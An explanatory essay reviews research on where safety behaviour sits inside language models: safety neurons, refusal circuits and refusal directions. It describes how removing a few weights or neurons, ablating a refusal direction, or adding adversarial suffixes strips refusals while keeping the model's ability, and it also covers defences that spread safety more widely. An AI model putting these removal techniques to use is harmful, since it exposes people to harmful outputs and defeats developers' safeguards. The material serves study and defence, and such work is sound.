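# What Xiaozhi Wang's safety-neuron findings suggest about the fragility of safety behavior in language models

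## What the safety-neuron experiments found

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text, then to follow instructions, then to refuse harmful requests. Safety neurons are the units inside a model whose activity changes most during safety training, and whose activity, copied into a model without that training, makes it safer. They make up about 5% of all units of their kind in the models researchers have examined. This could mean that safety training is fragile, and that someone could switch off this 5% and keep a useful model that refuses nothing, but that depends a good deal on how the researchers arrived at the number.

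Xiaozhi Wang, who studies the inner mechanisms of language models, has been an assistant professor at Tsinghua's Shenzhen International Graduate School since August 2025, according to his staff page, *Wang Xiaozhi*. He and Jianhui Chen are joint first authors of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, the source of the 5% figure. The first version, from June 2024, reports experiments on three openly available models: Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The version the team presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 adds a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B.

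### Neurons, safety training and patching

All four models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. This list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. An attention block adds information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block adds the result of processing the token on its own. A neuron is one unit in the middle layer of a feed-forward block. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, write the output of the block as a sum over its neurons:

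$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i=\sigma(k_i\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream entering the block. The product $k_i\cdot x$ measures how well $x$ matches the input weights of neuron $i$, and the function $\sigma$ turns that match into the activation $m_i$. The block then scales the neuron's value vector $v_i$ by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Newer models use a gated variant of this block, but the same kind of sum describes it. Llama2-7B has 352,256 neurons, 11,008 in each of its 32 layers.

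Chen and Wang's team trained its own safety-aligned models in two steps. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers, using about 110,000 conversations between people and chatbots. The second was preference training with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Each item in a DPO dataset contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. The preference data came from conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a chatbot and marked which of two answers was worse. This process gives three versions of each model, which are the base, fine-tuned and DPO versions. The experiments treat only the DPO version as aligned, although the fine-tuned version already refuses some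 requests because its training conversations contain refusals.

Wang's team measured safety with a cost score, whereas much research on safety training reports an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fails to refuse. A separate model scores each answer, with lower scores for safer answers and zero as the line between harmless and harmful. On answers from the fine-tuned Llama2, the cost scores had a correlation of −0.77 with harmlessness grades from GPT-4. Safer answers get lower cost scores but higher harmlessness grades, so the negative correlation means the two graders mostly agreed.

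The remaining tools are ablation and activation patching. In ablation, researchers switch off a component, for instance by setting its activations to zero, to see what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, they replace chosen activations in one run with activations from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in", save some of the activations, and paste them into the Colosseum run. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", those activations carry information about the landmark.

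### How the team located the neurons

The team first looked for neurons that behave differently after DPO. It let the fine-tuned model answer 200 prompts and then fed the same text, prompts and answers together, to both the fine-tuned model and the DPO model. At every token of every answer it recorded each neuron's activation in both models, which gave around 40,000 pairs of values per neuron. The change score of neuron $i$ is the root-mean-square difference between the two:

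$$S_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{\text{fine-tuned}}(t)-a_i^{\text{DPO}}(t)\right)^2}$$

where $t$ runs over the $N$ answer tokens and $a_i(t)$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$. In words: take the gap between the two models at each token, square it, average the squares and take the root. Squaring keeps positive and negative gaps from cancelling out, and gives large gaps extra weight. The team ranked all neurons by this score. The scores drop off steeply. In Llama2-7B only 876 of the 341,248 neurons in the count scored above 0.1, and in all three of the 2024 models the top 20,000 ended at a score of about 0.035.

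A neuron can change a lot in training without mattering to the answer, so the ranking only yields candidates. To test them the team needed a form of patching that works for whole answers. Ordinary patching suits questions that a model settles in a word or so, like the one about the Colosseum. A refusal runs over many tokens, and each new token alters the input for the next. The team's solution, dynamic activation patching, repeats the patch at every step:

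1. Run the aligned model on the text so far and save the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. Run the unaligned model on the same text, overwrite those neurons with the saved values, and let all other neurons respond as they normally would.
3. Take the next token from this patched run and append it to the text.
4. Go back to the first step until the answer is complete.

The result is an answer from the unaligned model with the chosen neurons under the control of the aligned one. To express how much this helps, the team divides the improvement from patching by the improvement from alignment itself:

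$$C=\frac{\text{score of patched model}-\text{score of unaligned model}}{\text{score of aligned model}-\text{score of unaligned model}}$$

with each score an average over the test prompts. A value near 1 means that the chosen neurons bring over the whole safety gain, and a value near 0 means that they bring over none of it.

### How much safety the neurons carry

In the 2024 experiments, the team patched 20,000 neurons in each model, which is 5.7% of the neurons in Llama2-7B, 4.4% in Mistral-7B and 2.9% in Gemma-7B. The team set the cut-off as a fixed count, so "about 5%" is an approximation.

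On BeaverTails, a set of questions that invite harmful answers, the fine-tuned Llama2 model had an average cost score of −2.4 and the aligned model −11.8. Patching 20,000 neurons lowered the fine-tuned model's score to −12.0. Patching therefore improved the score by 9.6 points and alignment improved it by 9.4, so $C$ is about 1.02, meaning the patched model was as safe as the aligned one on this test.

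Two controls suggest that the effect depends on which neurons are patched. Patching the same number of randomly chosen neurons did far less. The effect also faded quickly when the team patched successive blocks of 20,000 neurons with lower and lower change scores.

Results for other models and tests were less clear-cut. The next table gives the 2025 values of $C$ in percent, taken from a third-party summary, Paper Notes' *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*. RedTeam consists of attack prompts written by hand, HarmBench is a standard list of harmful behaviors, and JailBreakLLMs contains prompts that users had shared online to get around refusals.

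| Model and starting point | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B, fine-tuned | 101 | 101 | 76 | 73 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 90 | 80 | 74 | 75 |
| Gemma-7B, fine-tuned | 96 | 84 | 79 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 83 | 81 | 68 | 83 |
| Llama2-7B, base | 56 | 65 | 63 | 78 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 71 | 63 | 134 | 103 |

Across the sixteen values for fine-tuned models, patching restores an average of 83% of safety performance. Three values are above 90% and one is exactly 90%. The abstract of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* therefore describes the better results when it reports that patching restores over 90% of safety performance across various benchmarks. On HarmBench, the weakest test for three of the four models, the values range from 68% to 79%.

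Starting from the base model, recovery is mostly lower still, and for Llama2 it drops to between 56% and 78%. This is not very surprising, because the base model lacks two rounds of training and the team ranked neurons by what changed in the second. Mistral's 134% on HarmBench is the exception, but I would put little weight on it, since a ratio like $C$ can exceed 100% and becomes erratic when the gap between the unaligned and the aligned model is small.

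Patching left general ability almost untouched: in the same summary, the measure of it moves by at most 0.05.

The team picked the neurons using prompts from one dataset and tested them on four others. Chen, Wang and their co-authors therefore describe the neurons as encoding "transferable mechanisms rather than shallow patterns". The transfer is limited, since neurons located with safety prompts worked better than those located with reasoning prompts. The team also found evidence of transfer when it trained a simple classifier on safety-neuron activations from BeaverTails, read at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. On four other datasets, the classifier predicted whether the answer would be harmful with an average accuracy of 79.4% in the 2024 version.

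The safety neurons are also stable across training runs. The team repeated the fine-tuning and DPO training five times with different random seeds, and the resulting lists of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%. The team concludes that the neurons already exist in the base model and that safety training uses them. This stability matters for the risk of removal, because neurons that changed with every training run would be harder to find. But all five runs used the same base model, dataset and training method, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a developer changes one of those.

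### Limits of the evidence

The most serious limitation is the training method. The team aligned its models with (IA)³, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns multipliers for activations, here only in the feed-forward blocks. For Llama2-7B, this means one multiplier per neuron, or about 0.005% of the number of parameters adjusted in full fine-tuning. Because this training cannot change the attention blocks' weights, it is less surprising that its effects appear in feed-forward neurons. Developers often adjust all of a model's weights, and the team acknowledges that the effect of this on safety neurons is unknown. The team's aligned Llama2 was also somewhat less safe than Meta's chat version, which scored −13.97 on BeaverTails.

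The models are small, with roughly three to eight billion parameters, and they are not enough to establish how the share of safety neurons changes with model size.

The team also did not work out how the neurons produce safer answers. One common way to interpret a neuron is to check which words and symbols its value vector makes more likely. For the top safety neurons in Llama2, these include conjunctions, closing brackets and words about food, with no visible link to harm or refusal.

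Yang and colleagues give a reason to be careful with the word "sparse". They used DPO to make four models produce less toxic text, then examined which neurons accounted for the drop. The 256 neurons whose value vectors lay closest to a "toxic" direction in the residual stream explained only 2.5% to 24% of it. Activations had shifted slightly across all feed-forward neurons, with 52% to 58% of neurons pushing away from toxicity and the rest pushing toward it. Patching the neurons that pushed away reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B, but less in Llama-3.1-8B, where patching lowered it from 0.496 to 0.278 and DPO lowered it to 0.241.

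This does not refute the 5% result. Yang and colleagues tested far fewer neurons and selected them by the direction of their value vectors rather than by how much their activations changed. They also studied toxic language, which is narrower than harmful requests. Finally, they set each patched neuron to its average value after DPO, whereas Chen and Wang's team copied a new value from the aligned model at every token.

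That last difference affects what the 5% means. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patched component's value already reflects the clean version of everything in earlier layers. The values that Chen and Wang's team pasted in come from a full run of the aligned model, so the value of a neuron in layer 28 depends on a residual stream shaped by all the earlier layers, including the many neurons not on the list. Most of the safety neurons in Llama2 and Mistral are in the deep layers, where this influence is largest. The 5% is therefore the share of neurons one has to patch with the aligned model's activity to get most of its safety. The share that helps produce that activity could be much larger.

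### Sufficient and necessary

More fundamentally, the result does not establish that safety is easy to remove. A component is sufficient for a behavior if supplying it produces the behavior, and necessary if removing it ends the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither implies the other, and they illustrate this with small circuits. If a model refuses whenever component A or component B is active, A is sufficient for refusal but not necessary, because B can still produce a refusal after A is removed. If refusal requires both components, A is necessary but not sufficient, because supplying A without B does not produce a refusal.

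Real models contain the first kind of redundancy. Researchers have found attention heads that do little until someone disables another head, and then take over part of its job. In one study of this "Hydra effect", the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

Chen and Wang's team copied activations from aligned models into unaligned ones. This tested whether the activations are sufficient to produce safe behavior. The experiment did not switch off the safety neurons in an aligned model, so its results are consistent with two possibilities. If aligned models have other routes to a refusal, much of their safety might remain without these neurons. Alternatively, a few hundred of the 20,000 neurons might be indispensable, in which case safety would be easier to remove than the 5% figure suggests.

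The idea that safety behavior is fragile is thus an inference from Wang's results, not one of his findings. In 2024, the team warned about nearly the reverse, that an attacker might compromise a model's safety while preserving its safety neurons, making the model covertly malicious. The closest the team came to a removal test was a side experiment on neurons shared by safety and helpfulness, in which activations from a helpfulness-trained model made the safety-trained models less safe.

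## Whether a small set of neurons can be removed without breaking the model

The inference from sparse safety neurons to fragile safety has four premises:

1. A model's safe behavior depends on a small share of its components.
2. Someone with access to the model can find those components.
3. Disabling them leaves the model useful.
4. No other components take over their work.

If all four premises hold, anyone who can edit a model's weights can easily turn it into a capable model that refuses nothing. The patching experiments don't settle the last two premises, because they mostly added safety-neuron activations to unaligned models. To test those two, researchers have to remove components from aligned models and see what the models can still do.

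### Separating safety from general ability

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, ran an early removal test on Llama2-chat, the version of Llama 2 that Meta trained to refuse harmful requests. They worked with individual weights, the numbers in a model's weight matrices. They gave each weight an importance score, which estimates how much the model's predictions for a given set of answers would change if that weight were zero. They computed the score twice, once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions paired with ordinary answers.

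The team needed two scores because refusing takes general ability. In their example, a model asked for steps to commit fraud has to understand that the user wants a list of steps, recognize that fraud is illegal and harmful, and write a sentence that declines. Much of this is ordinary language use, so a weight can score high on refusals just because the model needs it for every kind of answer. When the team removed the weights with the highest safety scores, Llama2-7B-chat stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375 on these tests, which offer two or four options per question, so the model had lost nearly all the ability they measure.

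Wei and colleagues therefore removed only the weights that mattered most for refusals and did not also matter for ordinary answers. Removing under 3% of the model's weights this way brought the attack success rate close to 100%, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. When the test prompts came with additional attacks on the model's refusals, removing under 1% was enough, and accuracy stayed above 0.53.

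A fall in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.5 is substantial, because it removes about two-fifths of the model's margin over guessing. The team also counted any answer without the usual refusal phrases as a successful attack, so a garbled answer would also count. But a second method, which removed a few directions from each weight matrix instead of single weights, preserved accuracy better. One such edit kept accuracy at 0.58 while raising attack success to 71% in ordinary use and above 90% under attack.

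Later work found similar results in other models. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) disabled about 0.5% of the rows and columns in the weight matrices of three chat models. In Llama2-7B-Chat, average attack success rose from 4.2% to 87.2%, while the average score on a knowledge test and a math test fell from 36.5 to 34.8. Disabling the same number at random raised attack success only to 6.0%. Attack success reached 82.8% in Llama3-8B and 86.5% in Mistral-7B, with capability losses of 3.0 and 1.1 points. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-3-8B. In their main removal result, attack success rose from 0.8% to 96.9%, with 92.1% of general capability intact.

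So the premise that a model stays useful without these neurons holds up fairly well, at least for small models and short test questions. These tests might miss damage to the model's ability to do longer tasks, such as writing a program over many steps.

### What the percentages count

Wei's 3%, Wang's 5% and Zhao's figure of under 1% measure different things. The 5% comes from *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the Tsinghua paper.

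| | Wei and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | Single weight | Neuron in a feed-forward block | Row or column of a weight matrix, attention included |
| Basis for selection | Matters for refusals but not for ordinary answers | Activation changes most in safety training | Disabling it noticeably changes the model's processing of every harmful request in a set |
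| Test | Removal from an aligned model | Copying activations into an unaligned model | Removal from an aligned model |
| Share | Under 3% of weights | About 5% of neurons | Under 1% of parameters |

Converting neurons to weights makes the two results a little easier to compare. Each neuron in Llama2-7B has 12,288 weights: two sets of 4,096 on the input side, because the block is gated, and 4,096 in its value vector. Wang's 20,000 neurons therefore hold about 246 million weights, or 3.6% of the model. This is close to Wei's 3% by coincidence, since the two teams used different selection criteria and may not have picked the same parts of the model.

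The two teams also found safety-related components in different parts of the model. In Llama2-7B-Chat, 77% of the rows and columns that Zhao and colleagues identified are in attention blocks, which Chen and Wang's team did not search. Zhao's team could also break the model's safety by disabling only those in early layers, whereas most of the safety neurons that Chen and Wang's team found in Llama2 are in deep layers. Both results could hold if early components detect a harmful request and later ones use that information to produce a refusal. This would fit with the dependence of a deep neuron's activation on everything before it, but neither team tested this explanation.

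All of this supports the premise that someone with the weights can find components worth removing. Which components they find depends on the method and on the requests used in the search, so the evidence doesn't support the idea of one fixed set. Zhao and colleagues repeated their search in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, and the sets for any two languages typically overlapped by less than 30%. In 2026, *Who Transfers Safety?* identified a small group of neurons that regulates safety across languages. The two findings are compatible if each language has its own set and the sets share a small core.

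The search for safety neurons mostly fails for images. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined ten vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. For harmful text, they found 48 to 130 neurons per model whose activity drives refusals, less than 0.01% of the total. For harmful images, they found between zero and nine, and ablating those had no consistent effect on new images. The number of text neurons did not grow with model size. Qwen3-VL had 92 in its 8-billion-parameter version and 73 in its 32-billion-parameter version.

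### Neurons that serve both safety and helpfulness

Wang's own results give a reason to doubt that safety can be removed while usefulness stays. Chen and colleagues repeated the preference training with other goals, including helpfulness, reasoning and extracting information from text, and ranked the neurons by how much they changed each time. In Llama2, the safety ranking correlated strongly with the helpfulness ranking and much less with the others. About 15,000 of the 20,000 safety neurons were also important for helpfulness.

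The team then swapped activation patterns on these shared neurons. When the safety-trained Llama2 ran with activations from the helpfulness-trained one, its cost score rose by 9.7 points, meaning its answers were less safe, and its helpfulness score rose by 9.3. The reverse swap lowered the helpfulness-trained model's cost score by 12.9 points and its helpfulness score by 3.5. Safety training had lowered Llama2's cost score by 9.4 points, so the first swap undid all of that reduction. In Gemma, the same swap undid about half.

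The team explains the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that often comes with safety training, by proposing that safety and helpfulness rely on many of the same neurons but need different activation patterns in them. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* keeps this explanation in its 2025 version. However, the team scored helpfulness on the harmful questions in BeaverTails, where a model that answers will tend to look more helpful than one that refuses, so some of the trade-off comes from the choice of test.

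Setting a neuron shared by safety and helpfulness to zero removes both its safe pattern and its helpful pattern, so deleting all 20,000 safety neurons would probably make the model worse at helping people. Chen and colleagues did not try this. But the overlap does not protect against an attacker who leaves the neurons in place and shifts their activations, as the swap did. The swap needed a second model to supply the activations, but further training can also change them.

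Wei's results do not contradict this, because Wei and colleagues selected individual weights rather than whole neurons. A neuron can contribute to both safety and general ability while some of its 12,288 weights matter only for refusals. Shared neurons are therefore less of an obstacle to an attacker who can edit smaller units. Wei and colleagues also found less overlap between safety and general ability in feed-forward blocks than in attention blocks.

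### Whether other components take over

The way models lose their safety behavior hints at self-repair, which is what researchers call the kind of compensation seen in the Hydra effect. As Zhao and colleagues disabled more of Llama2-7B-Chat's safety-related rows and columns, harmful answers stayed fairly rare until the disabled share reached about 0.3%, then jumped. One would expect such a threshold if the remaining components can compensate for a few missing ones but not many.

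Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *SafeEvo*. They studied base models, which refuse some harmful requests even without safety training. Llama-3-8B refused 48% of the harmful requests in BeaverTails, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. In each model they searched for a refusal circuit, a small set of feed-forward units that lets the model refuse even when all other feed-forward units are off. The circuits they found contained less than 1% of the units, and with only those feed-forward units on, the models refused every harmful request in the test.

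Repeating the search on the same model produced different circuits, and two circuits shared on average 26% of their combined units. Yu and colleagues conclude that models implement refusal redundantly. Yet ablating a single circuit in the base models cut refusals on HarmBench to 0–0.63% and raised attack success from 33–48% to around 90%. Ablating the same number of random units had a much smaller effect.

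These two results seem to conflict, because other circuits that can refuse on their own should have kept refusals going. Overlap may be part of the explanation, since ablating one circuit also removes around two-fifths of another, perhaps including units that every refusal needs. The search method also matters. It looks for a circuit that refuses while the rest of the model complies with harmful requests, so it favors circuits whose removal ends refusals. The experiment shows that each model has such a circuit, but not that removing any working circuit would have the same effect. Ablating only the units that two circuits do not share would be a useful test.

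Safety behavior is fragile if removing just one set of neurons can disable it. Redundancy among safety neurons protects a model against random damage, but much less against someone who chooses which neurons to remove. Coalson and Hong (2026) make a similar argument about refusal directions in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. They argue that models encode refusal in several features, but that this redundancy is "not functional" because suppressing one feature can still disable refusals.

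The 26% overlap is also compatible with the overlap of more than 95% that Chen and Wang's team found across training runs. The 95% figure measures how consistently safety training changes the same neurons, while the *SafeEvo* figure measures how much the small sets of neurons that can produce refusals within one model overlap. A model could have dozens of such sets even if every training run changed the same neurons the most.

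Li and colleagues designed their search to find backup units. They located units whose activity made a refusal more likely, held those units at the level they have on harmless requests, and searched again, for three rounds in all. The first round found only 38% to 78% of the eventual total. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rounds found 76, 22 and 7 units. Some of the later finds may be units that were not tested in the first round, since each round could check only a limited number of candidates. In Gemma-4-31B, the third round still found 30 units, about as many as the second, so the search had not exhausted them.

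Ablating all the neurons found in the three rounds reduced refusals but did not eliminate them. Refusal rates fell by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out requests similar to those in the search, and by 2 to 21 points on a different set of harmful questions. On a third set, which the team chose because models usually refuse it, the drop averaged 43 points but ranged from 8 in Qwen3.5-9B to 87 in Qwen3-VL-2B. Some models mainly lost their stock refusal phrases and still declined in other words. General ability barely changed, with scores on a standard knowledge test shifting by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested on it.

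These drops are smaller than those in the other removal studies, but Li and colleagues also removed far fewer units, around 0.01% compared with 0.5% or more. Their results are consistent with a few units having a large effect and many others having a small one. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that suppressing just one well-chosen neuron can be enough to bypass a model's refusals.

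The premise that nothing takes over is therefore the weakest of the four as a general claim. Models have spare capacity for refusing, but in the models tested so far, it has mostly not been enough to withstand targeted removal.

### Training models to spread safety more widely

If safety is easy to remove because it is concentrated, developers could try to train models that spread it out. *Mask2Shield* (2026) argues that an attacker can remove refusals that depend on a few neurons and lose little else, but if refusals depend on many neurons, the attacker also has to delete parts of the network that the model needs for language and reasoning, and ends up with a worse model.

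A developer can switch off the neurons most strongly associated with safety and train the model to refuse harmful requests without them, which forces it to use other parts of the network. *Mask2Shield* simulates attacks using two measures of a neuron's role in safety from an earlier method, SafeNeuron. Because the neurons responsible for safety change during training, *NeuronGuard* (2026) adds a regular search for the neurons that dominate refusals and suppresses the new ones, so that no small group remains dominant.

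Coalson and Hong apply the same idea to directions in a model's activations. They find a direction that the model needs in order to refuse, block it, train the model to refuse without it, and repeat the process with all earlier directions still blocked. Across six types of prompt attack, average attack success fell to 1.6%, while the models still answered 88.5% of harmless requests. The retrained models also had several refusal directions that worked independently. However, resisting prompt attacks does not mean a model would also resist someone editing its network.

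Some evidence suggests that many different parts of a model can support safety behavior. As a control, Yu and colleagues gave models safety training that could change only randomly chosen units, equal in number to those in a refusal circuit. This still cut attack success on HarmBench from 50% to 20% in Llama-3-8B and from 40% to 13% in Mistral-7B-Instruct.

Their own proposal, however, does the opposite and confines safety training to a single refusal circuit. This brought attack success down further, to about 5% in both models, and in most comparisons led to fewer refusals of harmless requests than ordinary training. The team tested the resulting models for safety, general ability and excessive refusals, but not for how easily someone could remove the circuit. Concentrating safety may well reduce the compute needed to train it and make it easier to combine with helpfulness, but it would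 also leave an attacker with less to remove.

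## Whether a single refusal direction is a single point of failure

The studies in the previous section removed weights, neurons or other units. Researchers can also edit the residual stream, which holds a vector of thousands of numbers for each token. A direction in that vector space can correspond to a property of the text, such as its language or sentiment. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that in each of 13 chat models, one direction largely controls whether the model refuses.

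### A test in both directions

The team ran each model on harmful and on harmless requests and averaged the residual stream over each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Without any intervention, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the team removed the residual stream's component along $r$, refusal rates fell and the models gave unsafe answers. When the team added $r$ instead, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

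Arditi's team tested whether the refusal direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, whereas Chen and Wang's patching experiment tested only sufficiency. Arditi's result is therefore more direct evidence on fragility.

The team also measured how often the attack succeeded on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with and without each model's default system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation). The table gives the results in percent.

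| Model | Unedited, with system prompt | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The system prompt made little difference to the Qwen models but a large one to the Llama 2 models, whose default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines. The prompt offers little protection against someone who holds the weights, since they can leave it out. But the result suggests that the direction is not strictly necessary for avoiding harmful answers, because the edited Llama 2 models could still avoid most of them with the prompt in place.

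Removing the direction had little effect on the models' general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores changed by −1.4 to +0.1 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and by −0.7 to +1.5 points on a math test. Only TruthfulQA scores fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. That test includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, where a good answer can resemble a refusal.

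Prompts can also suppress the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues added an adversarial suffix (a string of text optimized to prevent refusals) to 128 harmful requests for Qwen 1.8B. Activity along the direction dropped to about the level seen with harmless requests, whereas it stayed high with random suffixes of the same length. They examined only one suffix in one model, but the result suggests that some attacks that don't require access to the weights exploit the same weakness.

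### How thousands of neurons can form one direction

At first sight, one direction and 20,000 safety neurons look like competing accounts of where safety is located. They are compatible, because a direction is a property of the residual stream and each neuron adds its own vector, $m_i v_i$, to that stream. If $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the activity along it is

$$\hat r\cdot x=\sum_i m_i\,(\hat r\cdot v_i)+\text{contributions from attention and the input}$$

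Many small terms in this sum can add up to a strong refusal signal. Chen and Wang's team identified safety neurons by their change in activation, but *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) ranks neurons by their term in the sum and calls the highest-ranked ones safety neurons. Switching these neurons off weakened the refusal signal from the attention heads that help produce refusals. Switching off the heads that respond to harmful words in the request had a smaller effect.

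A toy example shows why the number of directions can differ from the number of neurons. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the refusal direction is $(1, 0)$, and three neurons write to the stream. The model refuses if the first coordinate of the sum of their outputs is above 5.

| | Evenly spread model | Concentrated model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron A writes | (3, 2) | (7, 2) |
| Neuron B writes | (3, −3) | (1, −3) |
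| Neuron C writes | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Sum | (9, 0) | (9, 0) |
| Sum without neuron A | (6, −2) | (2, −2) |

Both models have the same refusal direction and the same total. Deleting neuron A from the evenly spread model leaves two-thirds of the refusal signal and a vector only 18 degrees from the original, and the model still refuses. In the concentrated model, the same deletion leaves a signal of 2, and the model complies. Removing the direction sets the first coordinate of every neuron's output to zero, which ends refusals in both models and leaves the second coordinates unchanged.

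A behavior is low-dimensional if it depends on few directions in the residual stream, and sparse if few neurons produce it. The evenly spread model is low-dimensional but not sparse, and a model could be the reverse if its few safety neurons all wrote in different directions. Arditi's result therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the 5% figure. But it does mean that spreading safety over more neurons won't help against an attacker who removes a direction if all those neurons still write along it.

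Real models show signs of both patterns. Yang and colleagues found that after toxicity training, most neurons had shifted by an average of 0.66% in Llama-3.1-8B and 16.71% in Mistral-7B, which resembles the evenly spread pattern. The result in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* is closer to the concentrated one.

### More than one direction

Later work has supported the removal result but not the idea that refusal has only one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Some categories concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others covered requests that were incomplete, were beyond the model's abilities or assumed the model was a person. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two directions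 was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

Steering along each of these directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. With a strong enough push along any of the 11, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the requests it should refuse and 93% to 100% of those it should answer. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused, for example with a moral judgment, a professional disclaimer or a statement that it has no body.

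Ablation gave less uniform results. Removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% remained for the categories unrelated to safety. In a second test, on requests from all categories, removing the same direction turned only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals into answers. That is hard to reconcile with the first test unless few of those requests were about safety. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories had a much larger effect, ending 81.1% of refusals in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen.

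Geometry may explain why steering carries over between categories better than ablation does. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, pushing the residual stream along one also moves it half as far along the other, so a large push can trigger either kind of refusal. But removing the first direction from a vector along the second leaves 87% of that vector's length. The mixed direction overlaps with the directions for all the categories, and Joad and colleagues conclude that the categories share a common core.

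Partial removal can also change the form of a refusal without ending it. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that when researchers ablated components of the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B, the model often deflected, changing the subject or the framing instead of refusing outright. In one test, explicit refusals fell from 65% to 40% of answers while deflections rose from 35% to 50%. Counting stock refusal phrases, as Wei and colleagues did, could misclassify these deflections as successful attacks.

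Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimization instead of by comparing averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of directions that control refusal. A cone contains every combination

$$r=\lambda_1 b_1+\dots+\lambda_n b_n,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

of $n$ perpendicular basis directions, apart from zero. The team found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models it tested, although in smaller models many directions in the larger cones had little effect.

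Perpendicular directions can still influence each other, because later layers mix them. The team therefore also searched for directions where ablating one leaves activity along the others unchanged throughout the model. It found several, and ablating any one of them raised attack success well above the level for a random direction. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together raised attack success further, and ablating four or more raised it above the rate for Arditi's single direction.

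As with the refusal circuits that Yu and colleagues found, having several refusal directions seems to give a model little protection, since removing just one ended some refusals. Although one direction doesn't fully describe refusal, a single well-chosen direction still comes close to being a single point of failure when someone has access to the weights.

### Refusing a request and recognizing harm

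A model that stops refusing might still represent a request as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence for this by comparing activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token before the model's answer, which comes after some formatting tokens. Activations at the end of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it, while those just before the answer clustered by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions computed from these two positions had a cosine similarity of only around 0.1.

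Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two have different roles. The team therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction seems to change how the model assesses the request, and the refusal direction mainly how it responds.

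*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B the harmfulness and refusal directions are closely aligned in the middle layers and nearly perpendicular in some late ones. It also found that when an attack hides the harmfulness of a request, a harmfulness signal can reappear while the model is writing the harmful answer, too late to stop it.

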